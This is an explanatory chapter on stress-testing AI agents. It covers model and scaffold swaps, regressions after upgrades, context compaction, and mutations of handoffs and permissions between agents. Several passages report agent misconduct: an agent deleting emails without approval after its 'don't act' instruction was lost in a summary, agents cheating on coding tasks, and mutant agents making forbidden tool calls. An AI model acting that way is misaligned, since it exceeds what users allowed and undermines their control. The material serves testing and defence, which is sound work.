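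A tester can separate a poor model from a poorly matched prompt by running the swap twice. The first run keeps the old prompt and shows what would happen if the model changed without warning. The second uses a prompt adapted to the new model and shows whether that model can do the job. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio adapts its prompts. Its developers run a set of tests on the new version, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then run a wider set of regression tests and add any new failures to the first set. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

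### Crossing models with scaffolds

Many authors call everything in an agent except the model its scaffold or harness. Running every model in every scaffold lets researchers separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in software projects. Their minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the average success rates over two runs.

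| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a method for dividing up the variation in such a grid. A model's effect is its own average minus the overall average, and a scaffold's effect is calculated the same way. The remainder is the interaction, which shows whether a scaffold suits one model better than the others:

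interaction = pair's score − (overall average + model effect + scaffold effect)

For GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold, this is 65.5 − (58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06) ≈ 2.3 points. For Kimi K2.6 in the same scaffold, it is about −1.7. Across all nine scores, the scaffolds account for about 88% of the variation and the models for 3%. The other 9% is a mix of chance and interaction between model and scaffold.

A different model ranks first in each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the two models swapped order in six of the nine comparisons. But three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

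In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) found nearly the opposite in public leaderboard results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the particular pairing for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5% among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. The 38% scaffold share estimated from all 166 runs is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold.

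The two studies are compatible because these shares depend on which models and scaffolds each study compares. Zhang and colleagues chose three closely matched models and designed three scaffolds to differ, while the leaderboards include models of very different strength. The scaffold may therefore matter more than the model after a swap between similar models, but the model will probably matter more after a large downgrade.

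Individual pairings of model and scaffold can still perform badly. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in web browsing, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. The evidence for customer service is weaker. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench's retail tasks, and the ranking changed with the scaffold. But it used only 15 tasks, and in three of the scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by a single task.

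A better scaffold may also make up for a weaker model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, the model HY4 scored 5.1 points more than the smaller HY4 Flash in the same scaffold. Moving HY4 to a better scaffold added 11.0 points. This suggests that HY4 Flash in the better scaffold could match HY4 in the worse one, but a tester would have to run that pairing to find out.

Weaker models may depend more on their scaffolds. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on programming tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a much more elaborate one. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, changing the scaffold changed Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, so the small gap may only mean that the scaffold matters little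 for Opus 4.5 on easier tasks.

### Swapping partway through a job

Some agents switch models partway through a job to save money, so the new model inherits a history that another model produced. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with series of linked tasks, such as buying several products that had to be compatible. One model did the first tasks, and another received the full history and did the rest.

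In the shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored about 35 points higher after inheriting the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B than after doing the earlier tasks itself. When the larger model inherited the small model's history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the small model did. Across all model pairs, performance shifted in the same directions, though by less, even when the earlier tasks had ended with the same successes and failures.

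Summarising the history helped when a stronger model took over. Across three kinds of task, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 23.7% with the small model's full history and 29.9% with a summary, but it still did worse than when it worked alone throughout. Summaries hurt when a weaker model took over, possibly because they removed useful information about the tasks, examples of how to do the work, or both.

A downgrade test that starts every conversation from the beginning would miss these effects. If the customer-service agent can change models during a conversation, the tester should also swap the model after the order lookup and then swap it back.

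### Tasks that a new version newly fails

Upgrades need testing too, because a new model can score higher on average and still fail tasks that the old one passed. In this invented example, the customer-service agent moves to a newer model and attempts the same 100 tasks.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Old version passes | New version passes | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 40 | 32 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
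| Refunds up to 200 dollars | 40 | 31 | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Refunds above 200 dollars | 20 | 17 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 86 | 13 | 7 |

The pass rate rises from 80% to 86%, but the agent gets much worse at large refunds, perhaps because the new model pays them itself instead of handing them over. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) call each new failure a negative flip.

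Their negative flip rate is the same calculation as the loss rate, which here is 7/80 (about 9%) for the whole suite and 6/17 (35%) for large refunds. Undoing an upgrade isn't automatically safe either, because going back to the old version would lose 13 of the 86 tasks that now pass (15%).

Some new failures in a single comparison will be due to chance. To reduce this problem, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested each model 50 times on 900 benchmark questions, covering three upgrades between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For every combination of upgrade and benchmark, the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Where the average score rose, by up to 7.3 points, the newer model still did reliably worse on as many as 8.3% of the questions. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), an update to a Llama model improved results on 11.0% of 2,000 questions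 and worsened them on 10.3%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

These studies used single questions, but agents can show the same pattern after other kinds of change. *The Regression Tax* (2026) gave agents libraries of skills and found 553 cases where an agent newly solved a task and 324 where it newly failed one.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) used a case study of toxic comment detection to argue that silent model updates require a new approach to regression testing. *MUSCLE* (2024) tried to prevent negative flips by training the new version further for compatibility with the old one. In classification tasks, this reduced negative flips by 40% for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1% to 5% for the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, where the two versions differed greatly in performance. Most agent owners can't retrain a commercial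 model in this way.

Predicting which tasks an update will break would allow owners to run fewer tests, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the most useful signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how far the two versions' probabilities had diverged helped more often. These signals require access to a model's internal values, which commercial suppliers generally don't provide, so the owner of an agent like the shop's has to rerun the suite.

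A model acting as evaluator can also change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that updating models that judge search results turned some correct judgements into wrong ones. How often this happened depended heavily on the judge's prompt. The tester should therefore keep the judge fixed when swapping the agent's model, because an error by a new judge may look like a fault in the agent.

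### Changes behind an unchanged name

The model can also change while its name stays the same. The table lists four such changes that testers can use as additional operators.

| Change | What differs | What a test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before it acts | Whether a cheaper setting still keeps the rules |
| Sampling settings | How random the choice of words is | Whether the agent works only at one level of randomness |
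| Quantisation | The precision of the model's stored numbers, which a host may reduce to save memory | Whether the agent still copies order numbers and amounts correctly |
| Provider | The company and software that run the model | Whether the agent relies on one company's default settings |

Bhardwaj's definition of the model includes its sampling settings, but neither model operator changes them. Changing one setting is a more precise test than replacing the whole model. Kapoor and colleagues compared low or no reasoning effort with high effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

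They also found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests to other providers, could by default use different quantisations of a model under the same name.

To detect a hidden change, the owner can collect many answers to a fixed set of prompts while the agent is working well, then collect new answers later and compare the two samples. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) frames this comparison as a statistical test of whether both samples come from the same distribution. If the model's weights are public, the owner can also produce the reference sample by running the published version.

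*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, together with a method that identifies a model from its answers. At one reseller, the answers from the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed significantly from those of the official models on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. The test covers only the prompts in the sample, so a swapped model can still pass. It could miss a change that affects only refunds, for example, so the shop should include some of its own tasks. A significant difference may mean only that the new version is wordier, so the owner still has to run the agent's test suite to check whether the change does any harm.

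Some model switching is deliberate. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* cites Anthropic as saying that safeguards sent fewer than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions to Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this in 8% of its benchmark tasks. A tester of Fable 5 would therefore need to record which model produced each answer.

### Forced swaps

Suppliers regularly retire old models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public software projects that moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, though only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to working products. Developers had to edit source code in 94% of cases because the model's name was written into it.

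Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. After a year's notice for one OpenAI service, about one change in seven came late, compared with 86% to 98% for three older Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. The OpenAI change also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

About 8% of the confirmed migrations involved a silent failure. In one dog breed identifier, calls to the retired model failed, but the code hid the error and the application answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In other projects, the replacement model rejected settings that the old one had accepted, so developers had to change more than the model name. Only 4.5% of developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

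On June 12, 2026, users of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lost access without notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the models. In response, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates their return to July 1.

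Claude Marketplaces, a site about Anthropic's products, reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or Claude Opus 4.8. Programs that requested Fable 5 by name received an error. InfoQ (2026) describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's most capable widely released model, at twice the price of Opus 4.8, so falling back to Opus 4.8 was a downgrade.

A shop can prepare for losing its main model with two tests. The first makes every call to that model fail and checks that the control logic switches to a chosen fallback model, or at least tells customers that the agent is unavailable. The second runs the full test suite on the fallback and checks first whether the agent breaks any rules. The shop should do this while the main model is still available, because after a withdrawal it can no longer run the original agent for comparison.

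## Cutting, padding and reordering the context

The context operators keep the model and change what it reads beyond its standing instructions. Bhardwaj defines three:

- **Truncation** keeps a fraction γ of the context, so |x| tokens become ⌊γ|x|⌋. It imitates a conversation that has outgrown the model's context window, the most text that the model can read at once.
- **Noise** adds irrelevant documents or passages, as a poor search might.
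- **Permutation** changes the order of segments, such as retrieved documents.

The truncation formula sets how much text to cut but not which text, and the choice of text matters more for the customer-service agent.

### Which part goes missing

Suppose the agent is close to settling the complaint about the cracked kettle, and the tester removes one piece of the history.

| Missing piece | Good response | Bad response |
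|---|---|---|
| The customer's first message | Ask what is wrong with the order | Guess the complaint |
| The question about the email address and its answer | Ask for the address again | Pay without checking identity |
| The reply from "check policy" | Call the tool again | Assume a typical refund rule |
| The confirmation from "issue refund" | Look for the payment in the shop's records | Pay a second time |

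Losing the result of a lookup costs one more call, but losing the record of an action can make the agent repeat it.

The harm depends little on the size of the cut. The email question and its answer take a few dozen tokens, while an order record may take hundreds. A test that keeps half the context could drop the complaint or the policy, depending on which end it cuts, so two testers using the same γ could get opposite results. Removing one named piece at a time is more informative.

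None of these cuts affects the five instructions, because the control logic resends the prompt at every step. But the cuts can remove rules in a user's message, such as a customer's request not to pay the refund to an old card, or the project rules that Khatri had to put in the user's message for Codex.

### What deployed agents do when space runs out

Deployed agents usually do something more selective than cutting off the oldest text. There are three common methods:

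- **Clearing old tool results.** By default, the feature in Anthropic's *Context editing* starts when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The older calls stay visible, so the model can still see that it looked up order 4417.
- **Summarising.** A model writes a summary that replaces the older turns, a process called compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep recent turns word for word, and can write their own summary instructions if the default ones lose something important.
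- **Storing notes.** The agent writes what it learns to files outside the context and reads them when needed, as Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes. If the developer combines notes with clearing, the model gets a warning before the clearing starts.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing context improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and that combining it with notes raised the gain to 39%. It doesn't give the baseline score, so a 29% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 52% or from 70% to 90%.

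Simple truncation imitates all of these methods poorly. A better operator is the agent's own compression, with the threshold lowered so that it starts early in a test. With some suppliers, the tester can then read the summary to see what it left out. OpenAI, however, encrypts the item that replaces the history and describes it as opaque, so the tester has to infer what was lost from the agent's later behaviour.

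### Hiding old results or summarising them

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared clearing with summarising on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One version of the agent kept its full history. Another hid all tool results except those from the last ten turns. A third summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task in dollars.

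| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, 1.12 | 15.0%, 0.55 | 16.0%, 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, 0.51 | 24.6%, 0.46 | 24.8%, 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, 1.29 | 54.8%, 0.61 | 53.8%, 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, 0.41 | 35.6%, 0.18 | 36.0%, 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, 0.56 | 36.4%, 0.24 | 31.4%, 0.25 |

Hiding old tool results cut the cost by about half for four of the five configurations. It works well for coding agents because tool results make up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn, and hiding them removes nothing the user or the agent wrote.

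Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking had statistically significant losses in their experiments, of 4 percentage points when old results were missing and 9 with summaries. A method that was safe for the four other models may therefore not be safe for the model a team uses.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with hidden results. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries raised the cost by up to 7%. On 50 of the tasks, a hybrid that hid old results first and summarised only very long runs was 7% cheaper than hiding alone and 11% cheaper than summarising alone.

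The best setting for one agent can fail on another. In OpenHands, another coding agent, keeping ten turns of results sharply lowered the solve rate, while keeping 58 turns matched the solve rate achieved with summaries. One likely reason is that OpenHands leaves failed attempts in its history, so ten turns contain less useful material.

### When a shorter context costs nothing

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) triggered summaries at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens during long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding software. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, although GPT-5.4 summarised its work at least 15 times per run on average at the lowest threshold. The paper's main explanation is that a coding agent can reopen a file if it forgets the contents, and that much of what it loses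 may be out of date, such as an old version of a file it has since edited.

GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust. On the research papers it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. These scores are imprecise because they come from only three papers, with two runs of each.

Tasks with nothing to reread give the opposite result. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older or smaller models on synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and about 0.50 with a shortened one. For an agent with an 80% success rate, doubling the steps would lower that rate to about 72% with the full history and 67% with the shortened one.

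Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The experiment can't rule out context length, because shortening the history also removed information the model could have used. It does show that truncation is risky when the context holds the only copy of a fact. *AgentLongBench* (2026) similarly found that, on puzzles where every earlier constraint matters, agents that retrieved parts of their history did worse than agents that read all of it.

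The customer-service agent is in between. It can look up the order and the policy again, but only the customer can repeat what they said.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

An agent can lose track of its rules even when its score doesn't drop. The software tasks in the study by Salle and colleagues came with three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no submission derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions asked for constraints that should persist. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule is hard to recover.

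The number of omitted rules varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These omissions don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a clearer effect on behaviour. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before its history was summarised, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, the user told it to continue but approved no deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

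Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction right after the summary, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. Keeping a rule in the context therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

Summaries also lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found that instructions about process survived least often.

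Overall, the real sessions lost 19% of constraints, while the summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested lost 83% of the constraints planted. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, which probably explains part of the difference. Keeping only the last five turns, their closest method to simple truncation, preserved almost none of the constraints from the first message.

Their remedy is to store constraints separately. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the control logic adds after every summary. For the shop, the list would hold requests such as "don't pay it to my old card". This method preserved more than 90% of constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on questions with two possible answers.

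### Separating length, distraction and position

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks appeared within a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context, and the agents mostly failed by losing track of the goal and repeating themselves. A longer history adds text, distractions and distance from the original request all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

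Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. The filler was either essays, which might distract the model, or blank space, which should distract it very little. In another version, they kept the model from attending to any of the filler, so only the distance between the facts and the question grew.

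Performance fell even then. With 30,000 skipped tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score dropped from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list of 50, and from 86% to 67% at school mathematics. Scores also dropped when blank space came before the facts and the question followed them directly, so the distance between the facts and the question wasn't the whole explanation either.

Retrieval failures don't explain the losses. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24%. Larger commercial models were more robust. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. These models are old by now, so the method will stay useful longer than the specific results.

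Du and colleagues also had models copy out the relevant facts and then answer from that short copy alone. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised a Mistral model's score on school mathematics from 36% to 67%. The method also added about 6 points when there was no filler, so the shorter input accounts for most, but not all, of the gain.

A tester can separate the causes for an agent by adding the same number of tokens in different forms. The success rates here are invented.

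| Added to the context | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| 20,000 blank tokens | 87% |
| 20,000 tokens about architecture | 84% |
| 20,000 tokens of refund terms for other products | 70% |

In this example, length alone lowers the score by 3 points, ordinary irrelevant text by another 3, and text that resembles the right policy by a further 14. Improving the document search would help the shop more than shortening the context. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) uses a finer version of this design, holding the context at 128,000 tokens and varying only the share of distracting passages.

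To test position, the tester moves the kettle's refund policy to the start, middle or end of the context without changing the text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this test famous by showing that models often missed facts in the middle of a long input. Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they moved a constraint through a conversation. Most of the summarising models preserved it better the closer it was to the end, and no better at the start than in the middle.

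### When reordering is valid

Shuffling retrieved documents is fair if each one makes sense on its own. For example, the 30-day rule for damaged goods means the same thing whether it comes before or after the warranty terms. Shuffling is unfair if one document refers to "the policy above", or if the documents are listed from newest to oldest and only their order shows which version is current.

Shuffling can also scatter facts that were next to each other. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that performance can fall significantly just because the evidence is dispersed. A tester who wants to measure the effect of position alone should therefore move related documents as a block.

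A conversation history is different because its order records what happened. In Anthropic's message format, each tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it, so a shuffle that puts the order record before the call to "look up order" creates an impossible history. If a shuffle puts the refund before the identity check, the history is plausible but false, and an agent that then apologises for paying too early has read it correctly. Shuffling the customer's messages can also make the history misleading. If the customer gives the order number as 4471 and then corrects it to 4417, reversing the messages makes the wrong number the latest one.

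Some reordering within a history is still valid. The agent could have checked the policy before looking up the order, so the tester can swap those two steps if each call stays with its result.

Some recent Claude models receive their own earlier reasoning along with the conversation, and Anthropic warns that changing an earlier turn can invalidate the reasoning in every later one. A mutant with an edited history may therefore also lose reasoning that the original had. A control run with the original order and no earlier reasoning would show how much that loss matters.

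### The agent's own mistakes as noise

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's own errors, once in its history, cause further errors. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

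When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer context. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, so the errors also reduced accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a pattern of mistakes.

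Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer to those answers in their reasoning. For models that didn't reason first, removing the earlier turns reduced the problem, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve it.

Removing errors from an agent's history isn't always wise, though. An old wrong answer has no value in the running-total task, but the customer-service agent can learn from a failed payment that something is wrong with the card. If it can't see the failure, it may try the same card again. A summary should keep the fact that an attempt failed and leave out the faulty reasoning behind it.

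Planted errors make a good noise operator. The tester can write a history in which the agent refunded a toaster for the same customer without checking identity, then send the kettle complaint. A control history of the same length includes the check. If the agent skips the check for the kettle only after the faulty history, it is copying the earlier mistake. Unlike a shuffled history, the faulty history describes events that could have happened in that order.

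### Noticing the gap

After its context is cut, an agent should notice what information is missing, then ask for it or look it up again. This is easier when a placeholder marks a removed result than when the context is simply truncated, which may leave no sign of the cut. *MatClaw* (2026), an agent for materials research, keeps an index of the steps it has removed so that it can find them and retrieve their full text when needed.

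Access to the old text doesn't guarantee better results. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agents where to find it, no model clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24.

A test should therefore record what the agent does about each missing fact, such as whether it calls "check policy" again when the policy result is gone or promises a refund without it. The tester should also count unnecessary questions, such as asking for the email address after every message. Running the same cut with and without a placeholder shows whether the agent failed because it didn't notice that information was missing or because it handled the gap badly.

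A model can't notice some gaps in its context, just as it can't notice a wrong delivery date that nothing contradicts. If a summary drops the customer's request not to use an old card, even an excellent model will send the refund to that card, and the fault is in the control logic that compressed the history.

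## Changing handoffs and permissions between agents

When one agent has too many tools or rules, its owner can divide the work among several. The shop might have a front-desk agent that reads each message, an orders agent that answers delivery questions, and a refunds agent that is the only one allowed to call "issue refund". The control logic then needs rules for which agents may pass conversations to which others (handoffs) and which agents may call which tools (permissions). None of Bhardwaj's twelve operators changes these rules.

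OpenAI's toolkit for building agents presents a handoff to the model as a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of `transfer_to_refund_agent`. By default, the second agent takes over the conversation and receives its whole history. Deleting a handoff therefore resembles deleting a tool, but it can do more damage because it may cut customers off from every tool that only the second agent can use.

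### A workflow as a graph

Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe a multi-agent workflow as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. Each edge means that an agent may use a tool, is forbidden to use a tool, or may hand over to another agent.

The main example is an airline customer service system taken from OpenAI's published sample code. A triage agent receives every message and has no tools. Only the FAQ agent may use the FAQ lookup tool, and only the seat agent may use the tool that changes seats. The triage agent can hand a conversation to either of these agents, and both can hand it back.

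This gives three agents, two allowed pairs of agent and tool, four forbidden pairs and four handoffs. Each of these 13 items is an obligation, something a thorough test suite should exercise. The idea comes from *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), an earlier study of the same workflows. A language model turns each obligation into a customer's message. For the allowed pair of seat agent and seat tool, the customer might ask for a window seat. For a forbidden pair, the model writes a message meant to tempt an agent into using a tool it may not use.

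### Fourteen operators

The operators fall into four families, and each makes one change to the graph or to the text and tools attached to it. The table shows them applied to the airline.

| Family | Operator | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove | The triage agent can't hand over to the FAQ agent |
| Handoffs | Redirect | The handoff meant for the FAQ agent goes to the seat agent |
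| Handoffs | Reverse | None, because every handoff already exists in both directions |
| Handoffs | Add | The FAQ agent can hand over directly to the seat agent |
| Tools | Remove | The FAQ agent loses the FAQ lookup |
| Tools | Redirect | The FAQ agent gets the seat tool instead of the FAQ lookup |
| Tools | Break | The FAQ lookup returns an error or a malformed reply |
| Tools | Rename | The seat tool gets a similar name |
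| Permissions | Grant | The FAQ agent may now change seats |
| Permissions | Revoke | The seat agent may no longer change seats |
| Permissions | Delete restriction | The ban on the FAQ agent changing seats disappears, but no permission replaces it |
| Agents | Remove | The FAQ agent disappears, with all its connections |
| Agents | Swap instructions | None, because both specialists have the same instruction text |
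| Agents | Delete instructions | The FAQ agent loses its instruction text |

This small workflow yields 35 mutants. Most of them should change the agents' behaviour on at least one task, but an added handoff might never affect it.

The catalogue fills much of the gap in Bhardwaj's operators, but none of its fourteen operators removes a stopping rule, a retry limit or an approval step. A tester still has to delete by hand the line that ends the shop's run once "pass to a human" succeeds.

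### Three ways to kill a mutant

Kahani and Bagherzadeh compare each mutant's traces with the original's and use three criteria:

- **Changed coordination:** The mutant uses a different set of tools, makes different handoffs or has different attempts blocked. The order of events doesn't matter.
- **Changed outcome:** The final reply switches between completing the task and refusing or being unable to, or the tools and handoffs come in a different sequence.
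- **Forbidden call:** The mutant successfully calls a tool that the original forbids to that agent.

If the FAQ lookup returns an error, the FAQ agent still calls it, so the coordination may be the same, but the agent can no longer answer and the outcome changes. If the FAQ agent gains access to the seat tool and moves a passenger to a window seat, the passenger may be happy, but the call breaks the original rules. Only the forbidden-call criterion detects this breach.

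The second criterion would catch a shop agent that pays a refund before checking the policy, but the first would not, because it ignores order.

### The experiment

The ten workflows, all built with OpenAI's toolkit, include research assistants, an investment adviser and a simulated group of venture capitalists. Together they have 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 obligations. The operators could have produced 1,873 mutants, but limits on the number per operator reduced this to 1,084. The experiment took 29,601 runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini, which also wrote the test messages.

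Each test ran three times on the original and three times on the mutant. The original's runs established its usual trace, and a test killed the mutant if at least two of the mutant's runs differed from that trace. For the forbidden-call criterion, at least two runs had to contain a forbidden call.

The table compares the mutation scores of four test suites, with the number of killable mutants in brackets. The developer suite imitates a quick check before release, and covers the agents within two handoffs of the entry point and the tools they may use. The random suite covers a random 10% of the obligations. The task suite is designed to reach every agent once and to use one tool for each agent that has any. The full suite has a test for every obligation.

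| Suite | Coordination (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Forbidden call (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The developer suite, the best of the three smaller ones, missed 78 of the 177 mutants that made forbidden calls. The next table shows the outcome scores for each operator.

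| Operator | Developer | Random | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove handoff | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Redirect handoff | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Reverse handoff | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Add handoff | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Remove tool | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Redirect tool | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Break tool | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Rename tool | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Grant permission | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
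| Revoke permission | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Delete restriction | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Remove agent | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Swap instructions | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Delete instructions | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The developer suite catches nearly every lost tool or permission because it uses every tool near the entry point. It is much worse at catching added permissions or removed restrictions.

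### Why an added permission goes unnoticed

Removing a tool breaks every task that needs it, but adding one leaves the existing tasks working. If the shop's orders agent gains access to "issue refund", every test about a late parcel will still pass. To detect the extra permission reliably, a test has to include a situation where the agent might misuse it, such as a customer demanding a refund from the orders agent.

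In their earlier study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote tempting messages for all four forbidden pairs in the airline workflow, but none led to the intended call. For example, a request to change a seat went to the seat agent, which is allowed to do it. Good routing can therefore hide a bad permission until a customer makes the request while talking to the wrong agent. To test for this, the tester can start the conversation with the FAQ agent, or have the customer ask about baggage first and then request a new seat.

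The low scores for deleted restrictions, from 0.19 to 0.28, support this explanation less than they seem to. In their introduction, Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe deleting a restriction as granting the forbidden action, but in their method section they explain that the agent still cannot call the tool because nothing adds a permission. The results fit the method section, since none of the 126 mutants with a deleted restriction made a forbidden call, whereas 116 of the 126 mutants that explicitly granted permission did. The mutants with deleted restrictions were harder to catch than those with explicit grants, but also less dangerous.

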